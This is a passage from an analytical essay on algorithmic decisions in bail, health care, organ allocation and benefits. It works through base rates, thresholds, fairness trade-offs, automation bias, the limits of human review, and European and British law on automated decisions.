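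Jeffrey's proposal also requires the expert's figure to reach the person who decides, and often it does not. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers must, for practical reasons, make value judgments when they advise. A common example is the label "high risk", which may be all a judge sees after an American risk tool sorts defendants into categories. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how often such a label is right when the risk is a new arrest for violence, which happens to only 2 to 5 per cent of defendants in most places.

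Suppose 3 per cent of defendants, or 30 in 1,000, will be arrested for violence. A tool flags 18 of those 30 and 97 of the other 970. This makes it six times as likely to flag someone who will be arrested for violence as someone who won't, which is the top of the range Pollanen finds for current tools. Yet only 18 of its 115 flags, about 16 per cent, are right. For half the flags to be right, that ratio would have to be about 32 instead of six. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves the defendants in the same order. Pollanen wants risk reports to state the uncertainty in plain language. The judge would then make the decision that somebody else now makes by choosing the word "high".

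### The threshold

Even a judge who receives the bare probability needs a threshold, and the bank's method for deciding which card payments to block can supply one. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will do some harm if released, *c_D* the cost of jailing someone who would have done no harm, and *c_R* the cost of releasing someone who does harm. Jail is the less costly choice when

*p* × *c_R* > (1 − *p*) × *c_D*

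which rearranges to

*p* > *c_D*/(*c_D* + *c_R*)

If a harmful release and a needless detention are equally bad, the threshold for detention is a 50 per cent risk. If a harmful release is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 30 per cent risk would be released under the first threshold and jailed under the second.

So far this supports the division between facts and values, since the costs are separate from *p* and a person can choose them. But the rule also contains a less obvious choice about whose detention counts as a cost. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) counts costs as the rule does, and gives a threshold of about 33 per cent when missing an arrest is twice as bad as wrongly forecasting one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a threshold of 50 per cent when preventing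 a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone. Its threshold is higher because it counts the cost of jail for everyone who is jailed, whereas the rule above counts it only for people who would have done no harm.

Before choosing a ratio, somebody must decide whether jail counts as a harm to a person who would have committed a crime if released. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) argue that American law requires courts to count that harm in full, because a court may not punish anyone before trial. They accept that many people feel differently about a defendant who has probably threatened someone.

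Stevenson and Mayson also tried to measure how bad jail is compared with crime. They asked people to imagine being jailed and being a victim, and to choose, for example, between a month in jail and being burgled. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, sex and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

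By the median survey answer, a court could justify a month's detention only if it was certain to prevent an assault or something equally bad. But in studies of one widely used risk tool, defendants in the highest-risk group had only a 2.5 per cent chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. The court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence, which would be justified only if the offence was at least forty times as bad as a month in jail. The survey leaves out the cost to the public and the fear that crime causes in a neighbourhood, though Stevenson and Mayson expect jail to have similar wider effects. Someone who weighs the harms differently could reject the median answer, but a better forecast would not be a reason to reject it.

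The weight given to bad outcomes relative to needless harshness also affects any attempt to measure who decides better. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) compares a risk tool's recommendations with the best decision in each case, either a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a signed promise, or a cash bond, which requires money. The researchers had to repeat the calculation for a range of weights. A signature bond was best in the vast majority of cases unless they assumed that a bad outcome was much worse than needless harshness. A tool that often recommended cash bonds would therefore look too harsh to one evaluator and sensible to another who gave bad outcomes more weight.

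### What to predict

A court can publish its probability threshold and invite criticism. The choice of what to predict is easier to miss, because it happens before anyone sees a probability. In a hospital, that choice helps determine which patients get treatment, so the hospital cannot set it aside as easily as defenders of value-free science could, by treating the choice of problem as something that comes before the science.

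American health systems use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that predicted how much a patient's care would cost. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave them lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those offered extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

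The program predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, so a hospital that tested only the accuracy of the forecasts would not have found the problem. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one lives near a clinic and costs $9,000 a year to treat, while the other can't get time off work and costs $5,000. A program that predicts both costs exactly will still give the first person priority for extra nursing. If the aim is to help whoever is sicker, that ranking is wrong, because the two are equally sick.

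*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one program at one academic medical centre. But the manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

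The new target was better, but it still involved a choice about whom to help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the aim of such programs as finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care. These may not be the sickest patients. Someone with five advanced illnesses might gain little from a nurse's calls, while someone with early heart disease might avoid years of illness. Whether a hospital predicts sickness or benefit therefore determines whether it favours the worst-off or those it can help most. Kozlovski doubts that this ethical question about health resources always has an objective answer, and a programmer could settle it by choosing which column of data to predict.

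Courts have a similar problem because they can't observe crimes, only arrests and convictions. Police often arrest Black people at higher rates than white people who commit the same minor offences, so a program that predicts any new arrest will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that many designers therefore predict arrests for violence, where researchers think the records are less distorted. But these arrests are much rarer. Suppose a tool is six times as likely to flag a defendant who will be arrested as one who won't. By Pollanen's formula, about two-thirds of its flags are correct if 25 per cent of defendants will be arrested for any offence, but only about 16 per cent are correct if 3 per cent will be arrested for violence. A court must choose whether to predict any arrest, which is a biased measure but can be predicted more reliably, or arrest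 for violence, which is the outcome it cares about but can't be predicted reliably.

Heavy policing also makes arrest records less useful for predicting violent offences. If people who would never commit a violent offence accumulate arrests because officers patrol their streets more often, a long record does less to distinguish them from people who would. Pollanen shows, in a simplified model, that a flag then cannot be as accurate for the heavily policed group, even if both groups commit violent offences at the same rate.

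### Which errors to make equal

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk score that Dressel and Farid tested, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, it had wrongly rated a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as high-risk. The developers replied that a high score was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were true, and mathematicians and computer scientists explained why in results published in 2016 and 2017.

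Three quantities determine the false positive rate. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of a group who will reoffend. Let *v* be the precision, the share of flags that are correct, and let *m* be the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. For every person in the group, the program correctly flags *b*(1 − *m*). Each correct flag comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, and the wrong flags fall on the 1 − *b* who won't reoffend. So

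false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second reoffend. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the program flags reoffend, and the program fails to flag 30 per cent of reoffenders.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
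| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Reoffenders missed | 150 | 60 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 233 of 500 | 93 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

A harmless person is about four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. No adjustment can remove this difference while keeping the precision and the share of reoffenders missed equal across the two groups, unless the base rates become equal or the program stops flagging people wrongly. To lower the first group's rate to 12 per cent without reducing the precision, the program would have to miss 82 or 83 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent.

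Corbett-Davies and Goel credit Alexandra Chouldechova with the general proof for precision and error rates, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues with a related proof about probability scores. The second proof concerns calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Except in special cases, a calibrated score can't also have the same average in each group both for people who reoffend and for people who don't.

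Corbett-Davies and Goel regard most of the competing measures as poor definitions of fairness, so they do not think these results reveal a tragic conflict. If more people in one group are truly above the threshold, that group's error rates will usually differ from other groups' even when the program treats every individual alike. They would use the most accurate risk estimates available and apply one threshold to everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

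*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that the best way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each group. A court might then release a defendant with a 35 per cent risk from one group and jail a defendant with the same risk from the other. Most people would probably find that hard to justify to the jailed defendant. But under a single threshold, an innocent member of the first group can complain that the program is four times as likely to flag her as an innocent member of the other. Choosing between these complaints requires a view about fairness, and testing the program's accuracy cannot provide one.

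Using the most accurate estimate raises a moral question. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, because the score did not account for sex. Wisconsin corrects this error by using separate tools for women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel think that ignoring sex here discriminates against women. Someone who believes that the state should never jail a man partly because he is a man would accept the less accurate score.

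### Setting the values once, in the open

People could perhaps make all these choices once, publicly, and leave a machine to apply them. Organ allocation comes closest to this arrangement, because organs are scarce, hospitals must allocate them within hours, and few people want a surgeon's sympathies to determine who lives.

In March 2023 the network that runs organ allocation in the United States began to rank people waiting for lungs by a score of up to 100 points. The score gave 25 points for medical urgency, 25 for the chance of surviving five years after a transplant, and 15 for traits that make a match hard to find, such as blood type or height. Children received 20 points, and people who had once donated an organ received 5. The other 10 depended on how easily the lungs could reach the patient.

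The weights given to urgency and survival can decide which patient gets the lungs. Suppose patient A gets 80 per cent of the points for urgency and 40 per cent of those for survival, patient B gets 32 and 84 per cent, and they are otherwise equal. If both criteria carry 25 points, A wins by 30 points to 29. If urgency carries 20 points and survival 30, B wins by 31.6 to 28. Anyone who dislikes the result can see which number to dispute, which a defendant usually can't do when a judge weighs the factors privately.

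To help choose the weights, the network asked patients, transplant staff and members of the public to compare the criteria in pairs. Such answers may not apply to other kinds of decision. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Participants chose, for instance, between a system that strongly favoured one group but was otherwise correct and a system that favoured nobody but was often wrong. Their preferences depended heavily on the setting, so a hospital cannot take its weights from a survey about mortgages. Many participants also regarded an unfair result as inaccurate, so they did not start out separating accuracy from fairness, the two qualities the researchers had asked them to trade off.

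For lungs, the people who set the values could not do so just once and had to keep checking the score's effects. People with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to people with other blood types. The new score at first gave type O patients too little credit for this disadvantage, and they received fewer transplants than the network had intended. The network gave them more points in September 2023. This is a point in favour of open weights, because officials could see the effect within months and change a published number.

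Other values may never appear among the weights. Britain's 2018 scheme for livers ranked many adults by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one, but it counted only the next five years. Suppose a woman of 30 would live for three of those years without a transplant and all five with one. Her gain counts as two years, even if she might live another forty. A man of 65 who would live for one year without a transplant and four and a half with it gains three and a half, so he ranks above her. A statistician may prefer a five-year limit because forecasts become unreliable after that, but for the patient it means that any years she would live beyond the fifth don't count.

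Kidney allocation in the United States had a similar measurement fault. Patients could start to build up waiting time before dialysis once their estimated kidney function fell to 20 units, and the rule was the same for everyone. But a common formula for estimating kidney function raised the result for Black patients by about 16 per cent. A Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 scored nearly 21, and had to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time. The network banned race-based formulas for this purpose in 2022 and then required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. A committee that debated only how many points to give for waiting time could have missed the fault.

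These faults were at least in formulas that people could read. A language model that ranked patients would bring preferences from its training that nobody had chosen as weights. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identified 17 ways of dividing roles between people and language models in 113 papers, and tested them on real diagnostic cases. The role that researchers gave the model could change its answer. The паper also cites a finding that language models lean towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas. A model might therefore answer no when a doctor asks whether to give the lungs to the older of two patients, and no again when the doctor asks about the younger. A hospital could discover this bias by asking both questions, but only if it suspected that the wording mattered.

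## Whether a person's approval makes a machine's decision a human one

A hospital that suspects a language model of hidden preferences can have a doctor approve each of its rankings. Courts, agencies and companies often require similar approval when they want to keep a decision under human control. This is level 3 on the five-level scale, where the system prepares the decision and nothing happens until a person signs. Although that person has the final say, their signature doesn't guarantee that they have decided anything.

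### What it takes to decide

A person who approves a machine's recommendation makes the decision herself only if she has time to think about the case, information to judge the recommendation by, and the authority to reach a different answer. She also has to use that authority when she disagrees.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. Nevada plans for each ruling on an unemployment appeal to take five minutes. At that pace, a referee could sign about 90 rulings in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Five minutes may be enough to notice that a recommendation contradicts itself, but not to read a hearing transcript.

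A reviewer who has only the information the system used has little to check its output against. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a program each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient, a flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the patient using different evidence, the chance is 83 per cent. But if the doctor looked at the same X-ray as the program and made the same mistakes, her agreement would leave the chance at 6.5 per cent.

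A person's authority over a machine's decision comes in degrees. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the theory of computation, where a program may pause to put a question to an outside source. They call the question real if different answers can lead to different results. Trivial monitoring involves no real questions, and the person can only let the process run or stop it. Endpoint action involves one, at the end. Involved interaction has several, and the answers affect what the program does next. A navigation system could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, give her a list to choose from, or work out the trip with her from the start.

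This classification shows whether a person can change the result, but not whether she would dare to. Chiodo and colleagues cite an account in which effective oversight requires understanding, power, suitable intentions and the self-control to act on one's own judgment. For Nevada's referees, agreeing with the tool is quicker than revising its ruling and avoids the investigation that follows a disagreement.

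It is also hard to tell from the outside whether reviewers use their authority, because a reviewer who approves everything may be supervising an excellent system or may have stopped reading the cases. An agency could find out by adding cases with known errors to those under review, as airports add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images that security staff check.

### Automation bias and "cognitive surrender"

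Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when one should check it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people follow a chatbot, in three experiments using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

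In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Access also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still thinks about the problem.

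The four-in-five figure overstates how much people deferred. The wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm, though it includes the many puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

More time didn't make people much more sceptical. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, and people with no time limit followed 74.6 per cent. But when participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right, they rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones,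 not just more suspicious.

Participants in these experiments solved puzzles with little at stake, so a doctor might be more careful. But a doctor who approves rankings rarely learns within seconds whether each one was right, and such quick feedback was part of what helped participants in the third experiment.

### Judges who overrule

Bail judges show the opposite problem, because they often overrule the program instead of approving its output automatically. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city on the American east coast where judges receive risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overruled 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

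A judge may overrule a program because she wants to release more people, which isn't a forecasting error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the program at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested again, and how many would have if she had released the 80 with the lowest scores. As in the New York studies, they used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

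Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program. On average, their overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the rate of misconduct among people released. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better to choose at random which recommendations to overrule. The weaker judges also overreacted when they heard that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in the misconduct rate.

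The other 10 per cent beat the program. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who were similar on the facts in the score, but they made better use of other information. In a survey, they gave more weight than the weaker judges to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race. It seems that about one judge in ten can reliably recognise something like Meehl's broken leg. These judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement but had no more experience than the others, so a court couldn't easily pick them out by their careers.

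The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. More time with the defendant might have improved their decisions, or given them more irrelevant details to react to. The result also depends on the law in this city, which lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The study therefore can't show that judges would do worse than a program at sentencing, where people disagree about the aims.

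Incentives also affect whether a judge follows a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. She attributes this to judges being able to point to the recommendation if a lenient decision goes wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the election, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges had the same legal authority to reject a recommendation throughout, but the election made using that authority riskier.

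### The arithmetic of review

Huq's point that reviewers can add errors as well as remove them can be made exact with three numbers. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review corrects *c*(1 − *a*) of all cases and spoils *wa*, so it improves accuracy only if

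*w* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

Suppose the system is right in 95 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches half its errors. In 1,000 cases she corrects 25 of 50 errors. If she also overturns 25 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 2.6 per cent, she has gained nothing, and if she overturns more, the results get worse. The margin shrinks as the system improves:

| System's accuracy | Share of errors the reviewer corrects | Wrong overturns at which review stops helping |
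|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who was useful when an agency installed its system may therefore do harm after an upgrade, without having become any less careful.

At the break-even point, half of her changes are right. An agency can therefore test its reviewers by re-examining only the cases they changed. If most of the changes were right, review is reducing errors. This holds when there are two possible answers, such as release or detain. When there are more, a reviewer can replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, as Shaw and Nave's participants did with about 7 per cent of the wrong answers they saw.

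The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight. If leaving an error in place does five times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct output, the limit in the 95 per cent case rises from 2.6 to about 13 per cent. An agency that reviews only refusals of disability benefit might reasonably accept that ratio, since a false refusal could leave someone without money for food. The ratio, like the threshold for detention, cannot be derived from the forecast.

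### People and machines together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On the measures used, people with a system did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

The results varied widely around the average. On decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and systems did worse than the better performer alone by 0.27 standard deviations. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did better by 0.19, but with only 34 results, this could be chance. Whether people or the system performed better alone mattered more than the type of task. Combinations outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the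 system, but did worse than the system alone by 0.54 when the system was better.

One research group found that combining people with a system lowered accuracy in one task and raised it in another, although the design was the same and the systems were equally accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the system was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer. If so, human review works best when the reviewer is already good at the task without the system.

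In more than 95 per cent of the combinations of people and systems, the person made the final choice after seeing the system's answer, which is how most sign-off works. Only three experiments gave people and systems separate parts of the task from the start. Those combinations did slightly better than people or systems alone, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, and finds the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, although the comparison can't show that the division was the cause. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and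 the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The shortfall is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

### When automation wins

Amin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, a person and a machine each estimate an unknown quantity from clues, some of which they share. The person's only mistake is to treat the machine's estimate as independent of her own, so she counts the shared clues twice. A doctor makes this mistake if she sees a shadow on a scan and takes the program's warning of possible cancer as a second reason for concern, when the warning is based on the same shadow.

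Let *k* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's evidence and *m* that of the machine's. Precision is the inverse of variance, so more precise evidence gives smaller errors. Let *λ* be the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The average squared error is 1/(*k* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*k* + *m*) for the machine alone. For the person who uses the machine and double-counts, it is

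1/*T* + 2*λm*/*T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *m*

The second term is the penalty for overlap. With *k* and *h* both set at 1 and *λ* at 0.6, the errors are:

| Machine's precision (*m*) | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine, double-counting | Person with machine, combining perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
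| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak machine makes the double-counting person slightly worse. The middling one helps her, and together they do better than either alone. The strong one does better without her. At this overlap, the machine starts to help her when *m* passes 0.4 and does better without her when *m* passes about 1.2. If she already has more than three-quarters of the machine's clues, the pair is not the best option at any value of *m*.

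A machine deciding alone never does better than a person who uses it and combines the evidence perfectly, because she can ignore whatever adds nothing. It also never does better if the person and the machine share no clues, since she then has nothing to double-count. In every other case, a machine that keeps improving eventually does better without the person, unless she learns to use it better. But it may never improve that far if it can't get some important evidence, such as a patient's manner at the bedside.

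In the right-hand column, even perfect use reduces the error only from 0.400 to 0.397 with the strong machine, which would hardly justify a doctor's time. The model also deals with estimates and assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, so it cannot show whether a person should decide how much a patient's age matters.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Applying this right requires determining when a decision is a machine's. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

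Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could have a clerk approve each loan refusal and claim that the article did not apply. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which estimated the probability that she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, the lender could say that a person had made it, and the woman would not have Article 22's protection against either of them.

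The ruling's test depends on how much a score influences the outcome, not on who signs the decision, which fits the evidence on automation bias. But the ruling doesn't define how much influence counts as strong. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score would meet the test, while one that overruled half its low scores, as the bail judges overruled half the recommendations to detain, probably wouldn't.

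British law now also considers whether a person's involvement is more than a formality. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Approval by a clerk who accepts whatever appears on her screen would presumably not count. The act also relaxed the rules by allowing most significant automated decisions, with safeguards, and keeping the tighter limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records.

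The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22, in a package dated 19 November 2025 according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The new wording would state when solely automated decisions are allowed and clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By June 2026, this proposal and its companion on AI had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and only the AI part had reached a provisional agreement, in May. Even if legislators adopt the change, the article will still cover only "solely" automated decisions, so companies will still have a reason to add a human signature.

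The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The puzzle experiments suggest that awareness may help less than quick feedback, which Article 14 doesn't require. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the package, which became law in July, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

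Chiodo and colleagues argue that both articles treat human involvement too simply and don't distinguish a person who can only stop a system from one whose answers shape the result. Article 14 would let a provider offer either kind of involvement, depending on the risks and the setting.

### Blame and reassurance

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 of these policies and found that they relied on people for oversight that, on the evidence, people mostly can't provide. Such a policy may be worse than none, because an agency can adopt a flawed program and avoid answering for the harm by pointing to the official who checks it. Green would require the agency to show, before it adopts a program, that the program suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. He would then give the public a chance to review that evidence.

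Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that the person who signs off on a machine's decision can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented, protecting the system and its makers. Unlike Matthias, who feared that nobody would be responsible, Elish feared that the wrong person would be. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions that they had rarely practised. Many accounts blamed pilot error.

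In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, the phrase refers to a real loop in which signals go from the machine to an operator and commands go back. In everyday usage, someone kept "in the loop" only receives information. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase lets companies suggest that a person directs the machine when that person is only kept informed, much as greenwashing suggests environmental benefits that don't exist. They advise readers to ask what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has measured it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim probable humanwashing.

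Reviewers may help even where nobody has measured their effect, and some agencies may sincerely believe that theirs do. Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 2024 review that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. In that review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with a superior system fell further short of that system's performance, but still did much better than people alone. A hospital that replaces a poor program with a good one will probably get better decisions from its doctors, even if the program alone would do better still.

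### Designing review that works

Defenders of review can accept most of this evidence and reply that it counts against careless arrangements rather than against review itself. The bird experiment, the best tenth of the bail judges and the participants who received feedback all show that a person can improve on a machine's answer. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on oversight suits everyone. A court could measure each judge's overrides, as they did, and give more freedom to the judges whose overrides help. It would have to explain why a defendant's chance of a second opinion depended on the judge, but that chance already varies between judges.

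Other remedies depend on the cause. If people double-count shared evidence, designers can build a program to predict what the reviewer is likely to miss, as Amin and colleagues suggest, or to separate out the evidence that is new to the reviewer. If people defer to an answer they have seen, an employer can have them record their own first. It can also protect reviewers who disagree with the machine, for instance by investigating a sample of approvals as well as every override. These measures take time, and a company that introduced the system to save time may not want them.

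Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a person answers many questions along the way, outsiders can follow the process more easily but have more trouble saying who was responsible for the result. If the person only makes a single choice at the end, responsibility is easier to trace to them, but they may understand little of what led up to that choice.

Review can also serve purposes besides accuracy, and appeals are the best example. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Thirty people whose claims it wrongly refused appeal, and so do 30 whose claims it correctly refused, so the system was right in only half of the appealed cases. A reviewer who corrects half the errors in these cases can wrongly overturn up to half the correct decisions before she adds more errors than she removes, compared with 2.6 per cent if she checked all 1,000 claims. She may also judge appeals more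 accurately, because claimants can bring evidence the system never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter.

Appeals help only those who make them. Twenty of the 50 errors never reach the reviewer, and the people they affect may be too ill or too frightened to complain. An agency therefore needs to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions as well.

An appeal can be worth having even for someone who loses it, because she can put her case to an official who has to consider it and give reasons. She doesn't get this when an official just signs a batch of recommendations. For the reasons to be the official's own, he needs to look at the evidence before he sees the system's recommendation, and he needs more than five minutes to do it.

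## Handing over professional and policy decisions

An official who studies the evidence before seeing the system's recommendation does most of the work that agencies usually buy such systems to avoid. Professionals and policymakers have long passed decisions to other people to save themselves work. Passing them to a machine raises further questions about who is qualified to decide, who is held responsible for mistakes and who sets the rules in practice.

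### Why people hand over decisions

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, studied the strategies people adopt in advance to avoid working out every choice on the spot. Choosing such a strategy is a second-order decision. A parent who always buckles the children into the back seat has adopted a rule and doesn't need to think about it on each trip. Other strategies include following a routine, taking a small reversible step, flipping a coin or delegating. Roughly, a rational person picks the strategy that minimizes the burden of deciding plus the harm from mistakes. The burden of deciding includes time, money, anxiety, boredom and later regret.

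The strategies differ in who does the work, and when. A rule takes a lot of thought to write but little to apply. Delegating takes little thought beforehand, but the delegate has to think hard when a case comes up. A parliament can do the difficult part itself by fixing a limit for each pollutant, or leave it to an agency by telling the agency to keep the air safe.

Giving a decision to a machine can resemble following a rule or delegating to a person. A benefits formula is a rule, and the people who wrote it did the thinking in advance. Asking a language model is more like delegation, except that no person has to do much thinking at any stage. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit treat strategies that take little effort before or during the choice, such as flipping a coin, as a separate group, and ask whether such strategies cause too many mistakes or too much unfairness. A good language model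 is far better than a coin and nearly as cheap to consult, so people may use it for decisions they would never have paid an expert to make.

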